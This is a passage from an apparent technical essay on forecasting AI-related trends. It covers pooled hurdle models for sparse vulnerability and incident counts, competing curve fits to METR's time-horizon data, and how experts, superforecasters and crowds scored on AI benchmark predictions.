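Pooling makes up for a short history by borrowing from similar series. Take an invented type of AI misuse with 0 reports in its first month and 6 in its second, an average of 3. Earlier types averaged 1 report a month. Suppose the forecaster gives that earlier average as much weight as four months of new data, which is called the prior strength:

weight on own data = own months / (own months + prior strength) = 2 / (2 + 4) = 1/3

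estimate = 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 1 = 1.67 reports a month

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the new series' average towards that of the earlier ones. If the series still averages 3 after twelve months, the weight on its own data rises to 0.75 and the estimate to 2.5. If the first two months had had no sightings, the series' own average would give a forecast of zero, while the pooled estimate would be 0.67.

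The forecaster can estimate the prior strength from past series. In the version for Poisson counts that Gudavadze (2026) describes in *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure*, it equals the mean of the past series' true rates divided by their variance, so the more the past series differ, the less they influence a new one. If the rates of earlier misuse types have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25, the strength is 4, as above. If the variance is 2, the strength is only 0.5, so the new series' own data get a weight of 0.8 and the estimate is 2.6.

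Bonhomme and Dulaunoy shrink both p and λ in this way. Their model learns only five numbers from the other vulnerabilities: two that describe how p varies, two that describe how λ varies, and α. The winners of M4 and M5 also learned from many series at once, but with far larger models.

### Results with pooling

In the main test, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy gave each model only the most recent 5 to 30 days of data. They ran the test on the 24 well-known vulnerabilities and then on the 200 with the most sightings. The table shows the CRPS.

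| Days of data | Pooled hurdle (24) | Unpooled hurdle (24) | Rolling mean (24) | Pooled hurdle (200) | Unpooled hurdle (200) | Rolling mean (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.221 | 0.293 | 0.320 | 0.127 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| 7 | 0.204 | 0.285 | 0.325 | 0.111 | 0.155 | 0.170 |
| 10 | 0.187 | 0.266 | 0.298 | 0.101 | 0.142 | 0.154 |
| 14 | 0.166 | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.098 | 0.131 | 0.140 |
| 21 | 0.158 | 0.216 | 0.231 | 0.091 | 0.114 | 0.120 |
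| 30 | 0.148 | 0.198 | 0.202 | 0.098 | 0.116 | 0.121 |

The pooled model was the most accurate at every length. With five days of data from the 24 vulnerabilities, its CRPS was 25% lower than the unpooled model's and 31% lower than the rolling mean's. It was more accurate with 10 days of data than the unpooled model was with 30. On the 200 vulnerabilities, it needed 7 days of data to beat the unpooled model with 30.

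After 30 days, the pooled model's CRPS was still 25% lower than the unpooled model's on the smaller set and 16% lower on the larger one. At a 21% activity rate, a month contains only about six active days, so the average burst size is uncertain. The advantage of pooling should fade as a series gets longer.

Two more elaborate versions did worse than the simpler pooled model. One also treated the numbers learned from other vulnerabilities as uncertain, and the other used a different distribution for the zeros. With 30 days of data, they scored 0.167 and 0.178, compared with 0.148 for the pooled model. The pooled model's 80% intervals already contained about 96% of outcomes, so allowing for more uncertainty made intervals that were too wide even wider.

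Pooling also improved forecasts of reported exploitation alone, with a CRPS of 0.080 from five days of data, compared with 0.110 for the rolling mean. But forecasting each type of sighting separately and adding the forecasts was slightly less accurate than forecasting the total directly. Published exploit code correlated most strongly with reported exploitation on the same day, so it did not give a clear early warning.

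The backtest probably overstates the gain for new vulnerabilities. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy estimated the population averages from the other vulnerabilities' full histories, including days after the forecast date, but this leak is probably small because it affects only five numbers. A more serious problem is that five days taken from a four-year history are usually quiet, while a vulnerability published five days ago is often in its first burst of sightings. The 200 vulnerabilities were also the most-sighted ones, so their average would be too high for an ordinary CVE.

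### Deaths in armed conflict

A hurdle model also did well on another sparse series. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, forecast monthly deaths from armed conflict in 13,110 map squares covering Africa and the Middle East. About 99% of the monthly counts in the test years were zero. Their main model, which learned from all the squares together, had a lower CRPS than every benchmark in each year from 2018 to 2023, beating the best benchmark by 0.3% to 10%. It also ranked first among entries for this map grid in a live forecasting challenge, with forecasts made before the outcomes were known.

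The last-value forecast did much worse than the model in 2023, with a CRPS of 9.75 compared with 0.21. This was probably because a few squares had very high death tolls in the last month of data, and the forecast repeated them all year. The last-value forecast can therefore be risky on a bursty series.

The benefit depends on what the forecast is for. Always forecasting zero had a lower absolute error than the main conflict model in three of the six years. In Gudavadze's simulations of airline bookings, pooling likewise gave better probabilities than separate estimates for each route but slightly larger absolute errors. These methods may be much more useful for preparing for bursts than for setting a single staffing figure, where they may add little.

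### What AI incident data would need

Pooling needs many comparable series. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes an export of MIT's AI Incident Tracker with 1,498 incidents in seven domains. The largest domain, malicious actors, has 567 incidents, and the smallest, socioeconomic and environmental harms, has 24. Seven series are too few to estimate how much the series differ. If their averages follow a bell curve, the upper end of a 95% interval for their variance is about 12 times the lower end. The ratio is 3.3 with 24 series and 1.5 with 200. The prior strength depends on that variance, so it is equally uncertain.

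Finer categories would provide more series. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents, records the date, developer, deployer and system name. Splitting by country is harder. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, taken from three collections that rely mainly on English-language sources, but does not classify them by country. It also warns that one product can generate many incidents, so incident counts overstate the amount of independent evidence.

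The closest parallel to a vulnerability may be a single deepfake app or jailbreak method, which can spread quickly after its release and then fade. A forecaster would need daily or weekly counts for dozens of past examples. The AI Incident Database adds only a few dozen incidents a month across all types, so platforms' abuse logs are a more likely source.

Data from different platforms may not be comparable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that companies find more violations when they invest more in detection, and that their criteria may change. If one platform counts abusive images and another counts banned accounts, the average of the two is meaningless as a starting point for a third platform.

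Some zeros are also missing data. Mengesha and colleagues explain that an incident enters a database only if someone detects the harm, recognises AI's role, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report. A country may have no recorded incidents because any of these steps failed. Gudavadze describes a similar problem with airline bookings, where a cancelled flight has no bookings whatever the demand. An airline can check its schedule and exclude those days, but a forecaster of AI incidents has no such record.

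The most serious difference is that sightings of a vulnerability usually fade after a burst, while deepfake incidents rose sharply after 2022. Shrinking a forecast towards the quieter average of past vulnerabilities therefore moves it in the right direction, but shrinking a deepfake forecast towards older averages in 2023 would have lowered it just as incidents were increasing. Pooling growth rates instead of levels might help, but a new AI model or reporting law can change many series at once, and averaging doesn't remove an error they all share.

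## METR's time horizons

Counts of incidents, abuse reports and software flaws grew in bursts, and a growth rate fitted to one period often failed to predict the next. METR's time horizons have grown far more steadily since the series began with GPT-2 in 2019. A model's time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The standard forecast simply assumes a constant growth rate. More complex forecasts use curves that level off or speed up. Forecasters also disagree about how many past years to use when estimating the growth rate.

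### From test results to a doubling time

METR first estimates a horizon for each AI model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled contractors attempt most of them as quickly as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

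probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of success when t = h. For example, a model with a horizon of 5 hours and a β of 0.7 would succeed on about 76% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 27% at 20-hour tasks.

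METR then takes the models that were the most capable at their release and fits a straight line through the logarithms of their horizons:

log h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope b. The line is straight in logarithms, so extending it assumes a constant growth rate. Unlike the rule worked by hand in earlier sections, this method uses every leading model to set the slope, not just the first and last. Its forecast also starts from the line instead of the latest value, so one lucky or unlucky measurement affects it less.

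Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR estimates the horizons without using the models' release dates, so the exponential trend is not built into the method.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR compared this exponential trend with a linear curve and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, and the exponential fitted much better. It rejected an S-curve because it saw no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

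### An S-curve with a turning point in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disputed this in February 2026. They took METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so γ is the ceiling that horizons approach. Growth speeds up until the curve reaches half the ceiling, then slows down. The fit put this turning point at 6 June 2025, already in the past. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The horizons are evidently in minutes, so the typical error was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

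The comparison favours the S-curve, so the gap is less decisive than it looks. Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve by minimising the squared error of the horizon itself, and they judged both curves by that measure. METR's line instead minimises the squared error of the horizon's logarithm. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

Fitting minutes instead of logarithms also gives more weight to models with longer horizons. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes and GPT-5's is 2 hours 17 minutes, so a forecast that is 10% too low is off by 0.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 13.7 minutes for GPT-5. After squaring, the GPT-5 error counts almost 1,200 times as much, although the two errors are equal on a logarithmic scale. The S-curve is therefore fitted mostly to the last few models, whose horizons happened to rise by similar numbers of minutes. A forecaster who needs accuracy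 in percentage terms should fit logarithms.

Ge and colleagues also scored the S-curve and the exponential on the data used to fit them, which favours the S-curve because it has three parameters and the exponential has two.

A second model in the paper treats AI capability as the product of two components, the base model and the reasoning training that began with OpenAI's o1, each following its own S-curve. The base component passed its turning point in November 2024, and the fit put the turning point for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The model's projections stay close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then flatten, so no measurement available in February could have distinguished the two forecasts.

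Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of staggered S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last component passes its turning point. Under their model, the trend continues as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving, and forecasters can't tell from past horizons whether they will. Ge and colleagues considered continued exponential growth plausible and wanted mainly to show that forecasts of it are fragile.

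The simple S-curve soon failed its first test. A curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, which here was June 2025. If the curve was below GPT-5's horizon then, two months before GPT-5's release, its ceiling was under about 4.6 hours. In December 2025, after the last model in the paper's data, METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On 20 February 2026 it added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Even the lower end of that estimate's 95% interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

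### Four curves that fit the past equally well

Moss (2026) made a more careful comparison in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, using the same data and error measure for every curve. Moss used a Bayesian model that estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together, and tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line corresponds to exponential growth in horizons, a quadratic to accelerating growth, and a power law to either slower or faster growth than exponential. The fourth shape levels off.

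All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differ by years:

| Shape | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

Each date is an average with a wide interval. Moss scored the fits by leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from the others. This protects against overfitting better than in-sample error, but most of the omitted observations lie between others in time, and a curve can predict these well and still extrapolate badly. A rolling backtest would be closer to actual forecasting, though the series may be too short for it to distinguish the four shapes.

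METR staff replied that the accelerating curves probably wouldn't fit the older models in the full record, which goes back to 2019. Moss refitted all four curve shapes with the older models included, and their scores still differed very little. The older data added a visible bend that no single smooth curve fit well.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The estimated date hardly differed from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

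Faster-than-exponential growth is hard to detect early. Suppose the horizon is 5 hours and the next doubling takes 4 months, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, which add up to 4/0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon would be infinite by then. But after one year it would be only 53 hours, compared with 40 under a constant doubling time. Measurements as uncertain as METR's could not distinguish the two trends at that point.

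*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growth can accelerate forever without reaching infinity on any particular date. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% is faster than exponential, but the total could stay finite at every date. The paper also warns that time horizons can go to infinity while other measures of intelligence do not. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gives a possible reason in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Long projects can usually be split into shorter pieces, so a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any length. A modest improvement in the model could then make its measured horizon enormous.

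### The choice of fitting window

For forecasts only a year ahead, the years used to measure growth matter more than the shape of the curve. Using all the data since 2019 gives a doubling time of about seven months, but recent windows give much shorter ones. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Moss estimated 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1) from the models on METR's newer task collection.

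The long window has many points and a stable slope. But if the growth rate changed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, the older points pull the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies. A short window reflects the new rate sooner but has few points. Kwa and colleagues had noticed a possible acceleration in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that this estimate rested on only six points.

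Six models are too few to estimate the doubling time precisely when each measured horizon is uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction. If horizons truly double every 4 months and six models come out at equal intervals over a year, the estimated doubling time will usually fall between 2.9 and 6.7 months, assuming independent measurement errors. With twelve models over two years, the range narrows to between 3.5 and 4.7 months. These ranges are somewhat too wide, because errors for different models are correlated and partly cancel in the slope. Still, they explain why a careful forecaster in 2025 could hesitate to abandon the seven-month doubling time.

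A small backtest, possible by the end of 2025, would have helped. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 4.8 hours about three and a half months later. Starting from GPT-5, the last-value forecast was 2.3 hours, a 210-day doubling time gave 3.3 hours, and a 135-day doubling time gave 4.0 hours. All three were too low, but the 135-day doubling time came closest. This tests only one step, and the result depends on a single company's release.

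The automation of AI research may explain the faster growth. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a METR investigation of Anthropic, which found that capabilities there advanced about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. The investigation attributed most of the continuing speed to AI automating research. The published measurement is an index of benchmark scores, not a time horizon. Even so, a known cause that is still operating is a better reason to forecast from recent growth than a good fit to a few points. Forecasters did not have this evidence in January 2026.

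The measured growth rate also depends on the task collection. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which has more long tasks and drops some flawed ones. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old collection and 89 on the new one. With the same model release dates, this difference raises a constant-growth forecast one year ahead by about 70%.

### The forecasts against METR's November 2026 update

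METR published a new analysis on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones and says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

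A horizon of about 5 hours in November 2025 would grow to 5 × 2^(12/3.6), or about 50 hours, a year later if it doubled every 3.6 months. The table compares this forecast with those other rules would have given from the same starting point.

| Rule | Forecast for November 2026 | Compared with 50 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | 5 hours | 10 times too low |
| 4-month doubling, growth rate halved | 14 hours | 3.6 times too low |
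| 7-month doubling (since 2019) | 16 hours | 3 times too low |
| 185-day doubling (2024) | 20 hours | 2.6 times too low |
| 135-day doubling (early 2025) | 33 hours | 1.5 times too low |
| 4-month doubling | 40 hours | 1.3 times too low |
| 109-day doubling (since 2024, old tasks) | 51 hours | about right |
| 89-day doubling (since 2024, new tasks) | 86 hours | 1.7 times too high |

The 50 hours is calculated by applying the reported growth rate to the old starting level, not measured, so the table mostly tests forecasts of the growth rate rather than the level. The reported rate is a slope fitted over several models, so it may not show a change within the year. But the errors of the last-value and seven-month forecasts are too large for these details to reverse the ranking.

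The forecast that halved the growth rate did badly, as it had on vulnerability counts, because growth did not slow. The S-curves failed for the same reason. The two-technology version was expected to diverge from METR's trend line in July 2026, so continued exponential growth in November is evidence against the plateau it predicted. However, four and a half months is a short test, and growth could still slow later.

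Measurements from early 2026 provide a partial check that doesn't depend on the November growth rate. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. For that date, the seven-month rule gave a forecast of 6.4 hours, the four-month rule gave 7.7 and the last value carried forward gave 5. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. All three forecasts were too low. The two growth rules were inside the interval, and the last-value forecast was just below it.

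### Cotra's forecast and its revision

The choice of window affected a public forecast by Cotra, an experienced forecaster. On 14 January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The long-run growth rate implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the median because recent growth might have been faster, though the evidence was ambiguous.

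Over the 13 months from the end of November 2025, Cotra's median implies a doubling every 5.7 months and the 80th percentile implies one every 4.3 months. Moss's central estimate is also 4.3 months, so a forecaster who continued the recent trend would have put the median at Cotra's 80th percentile. At a 3.6-month doubling time, the horizon would reach about 61 hours at the end of December 2026, two and a half times Cotra's median.

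Cotra revised the forecast on 5 March, after METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Opus 4.6. The new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Cotra gave more weight to individual tasks than to METR's estimate. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

Getting from 12 hours to 100 in the remaining ten months requires a doubling every 3.3 months. A doubling every 3.6 months would give about 82 hours in December if the forecast starts from Opus 4.6, or 61 if it starts from Opus 4.5. The revised guess is closer to both figures than the January median when errors are measured as ratios. In hours, the two forecasts miss 61 by almost the same amount, with the January median 37 too low and the revised guess at least 39 too high.

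A rule that extrapolated only the latest change would have forecast a much longer time horizon. The horizon rose from 5 to 12 hours in two and a half months, which is a doubling every two months, and continuing at that rate gives more than 300 hours by late November. One new release can justify updating the level, but it is weak evidence about the growth rate.

### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

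Long horizons are the hardest to measure because METR has few long tasks. In March 2026, METR described its collection as about 230 tasks ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. A horizon near the upper end therefore depends on a few results. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for leading models at the time, and noted that one or two extra successes would raise the horizon significantly.

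METR (2026) estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6 the interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper bound is more than 12 times the lower. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Most of Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours lay above that limit, so the forecast could not have been scored on this measure without new tasks.

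METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting 8 hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. According to METR, 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, while 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 4. Estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high on average, since an unusually high estimate is more likely to place a task among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

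Time horizons also depend on the choice of statistical curve. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its curve lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. In one test, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record but reduced its horizon from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it falls to 50% success at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and the horizon shorter.

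Excluding tasks with public descriptions cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Much of the difference came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had improved sharply. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. A mistake in METR's software, corrected in March, had raised recent horizons by as much as 20%.

METR's standard method estimates a separate slope β for every AI model. METR tried about a dozen alternatives and tested them by predicting each model's results on groups of related tasks that it had left out. The best was a simpler version with one slope for all models. The gain resembles that from pooling vulnerability sightings, because one model's results help to estimate another's curve.

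### Sturdy doubling times and uncertain levels

The growth rate of the time horizons is much less sensitive to these problems than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

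If every human time is wrong by the same factor c, every horizon h becomes c × h. Since log(c × h) = log c + log h, the trend line on a log scale moves up or down, but its slope stays the same.

A constant error still affects any forecast of the level. If the true horizon in November 2025 was 2.3 times smaller or larger than 5 hours, a 3.6-month doubling time gives a horizon of between 22 and 116 hours a year later. A 10% error in the doubling time gives a range of only 41 to 65 hours. Over longer periods the doubling time matters more, because its error compounds. An error of 2.3 times in the level shifts the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by a little over four months.

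An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short compared with easier ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR, so the doubling time is robust only if there is no such error.

### Equal multiples and real work

Forecasts that assume constant growth treat every doubling of the time horizon as the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026 with 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the pattern of successes, then related that difficulty to human time with a flexible curve shared by all the models. METR's method instead assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

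Nguyen and Fithian's curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, however long they take humans, so a small improvement can raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30. They conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of 10. Their curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did, with the largest gains for models whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes.

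This weakens the time horizon as a measure more than it weakens the trend. Nguyen and Fithian, who don't dispute the exponential growth, also plotted each model's estimated ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. A steady rise in METR's published horizons may therefore reflect a steady rise in ability, even if the hours are wrong for some models.

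The conversion could fail again beyond the range of the old tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line for tasks between 30 hours and several weeks long. Another flat stretch there could make horizons jump with little change in ability, and a steep stretch would make them stall while models keep improving. A constant-growth forecast of several hundred hours therefore depends on the conversion as well as on AI progress.

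Forecasts of horizons on test tasks also transfer poorly to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have results that software can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data on real research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The November update included tasks that need judgement, and models lagged on those too. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff assessed new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful.

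## Expert and crowd forecasts of AI benchmarks

METR's time horizons have no upper limit, but most AI benchmarks have a maximum score of 100%. Labs often publish only a handful of scores before models approach that maximum and researchers replace the benchmark with a harder one. This leaves little data for fitting a statistical model, so the usual alternative is to ask people for forecasts. They may be AI researchers, users of forecasting websites, or superforecasters, who were exceptionally accurate on earlier questions, mostly about world politics.

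### Extrapolating a score with a ceiling

If the best score on a benchmark rises from 10% to 25% in a year, a drift forecast continues the straight line, adding another 15 points to give 40% the next year. A constant-growth forecast multiplies the score by 2.5 again, giving 62.5% the next year and an impossible 156% the year after. The straight line also eventually passes 100%.

The logit transform avoids this by replacing the score p with

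logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The odds, p / (1 − p), are the number of problems solved for each one failed. The odds were 1/9 at 10% and 1/3 at 25%, so they tripled. If the trend continues as a straight line on the logit scale, the odds triple again each year, to 1, 3 and 9. The score is the odds divided by one plus the odds, which gives 50%, 75% and 90%.

| Rule | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
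|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Drift (straight line) | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Constant growth | 62.5% | 156% | 391% |
| Straight line in logits | 50% | 75% | 90% |

At very low scores, the logit rule almost matches constant growth. Near the top, it shrinks the share of failed problems by a roughly constant factor. If errors in the benchmark make some problems unsolvable, the forecaster can replace the 1 in the formula with a lower ceiling. A ceiling of 90% barely changes the first forecast, to 49%, but lowers the third from 90% to 83%.

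### Steinhardt's forecasts of MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had created the MATH benchmark of competition problems, commissioned forecasts of four benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The best MATH score was then 6.9%, and the forecasters predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Models' resistance to deliberately altered images improved more slowly than predicted.

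Steinhardt did not compare the forecasters with a simple rule. A last-value forecast for MATH would have been 43 points too low, while the forecasters were 38 points too low. However, the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. The best score before it was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the last-value forecast would have been almost exact and the forecasters would have been too high. A single outcome on a series that jumps like this is weak evidence about which method is better.

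Steinhardt registered a personal forecast in July 2022 and scored it a year later (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). MATH had reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of the forecast, so Steinhardt's median was slightly too high. MMLU had reached 86.4%, at the 66th percentile. Simple rules would have done worse on MATH. Repeating the last value gave 50.3%, 19 points too low, and repeating the previous rise gave about 93% on either a linear or a logit scale, 24 points too high.

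Steinhardt ranked the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus about level with his own forecast, and Hypermind's forecasters last. Hypermind's median forecast for accuracy on the MMLU benchmark was only 72.5%.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts, and has since checked 38 questions with known outcomes on AI, climate technology and weapons. Unlike Steinhardt, it also scored simple rules for comparison. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual participants failed to beat either a "no-change" rule or a rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence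 that it beat the trend rule.

This is the best direct comparison of people with simple rules, but it covers much more than AI. FRI says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. Questions about AI benchmarks fit neither description.

On the AI questions the participants were clearly too cautious. For each of four outcomes, FRI reports the probability that each group had given to what then happened:

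| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better here, although the two groups were equally accurate over all 38 questions.

### 421 forecasters on five benchmarks

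The most favourable record for human judgement comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Its 421 respondents, recruited mostly through X and a newsletter, predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. The table uses the results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* and adds the error of the last-value forecast, based on the best scores at the end of 2024.

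| Benchmark | End of 2024 | Median forecast | Outcome | Median's error | Last value's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |

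The forecasters beat the last-value forecast on all five benchmarks, but Epoch AI did not score a trend rule, which would have been a harder test. A logit trend rule would have needed a separate growth rate for each benchmark, because during 2025 the odds of success rose by a factor of 1.7 on SWE-bench Verified and by more than 8 on Cybench and OSWorld.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it, so combining the two groups cancelled much of the error.

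The survey also asked for 80% intervals. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the respondents' intervals contained the outcome, so they were very well calibrated. For the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only 58% of the intervals contained the outcome. The median revenue forecast was $16 billion a year and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, which is not typical of experts. Their belief in fast progress may be why they did better than the panels.

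### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, compares a wider range of forecasts with what happened, covering benchmarks, revenue, AI use at work and mathematical discoveries. Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), FRI's monthly survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), for example, had responses from 277 experts (computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and think-tank researchers), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

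Todd's ranking of the groups is:

- Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most.
- AI experts did better but were still too slow.
- Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months usually took between six and 18.

Todd, who was also on the panel, forecast in August 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most panellists expected lower scores. The best score was already about 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026, again above the average in every group, and models reached 53% a year before that date.

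Superforecasters also underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast was $225 billion, which may prove too high. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Todd compared forecasts with outcomes one by one, without a common error measure or a simple rule as a baseline, so the ranking is a judgement. Todd's verdict on company leaders is the least secure. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard of prominent predictions, found that only one of five settled forecasts came true. Three of the four misses were company leaders' predictions for 2025. The scorecard is compatible with Todd's verdict, because it counts a forecast that comes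 true a year late as a miss, while Todd would call it slightly optimistic.

Todd gives two reasons for the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between it and the older, slower trend, but the fast trend continued. Todd also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as implying a later rise from 10% to 12%, whereas on a logarithmic scale it implies a rise from 10% to 20%. On the logit scale it implies a rise to about 18.5%, so the two scales nearly agree at such low scores.

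### Simple rules on FrontierMath

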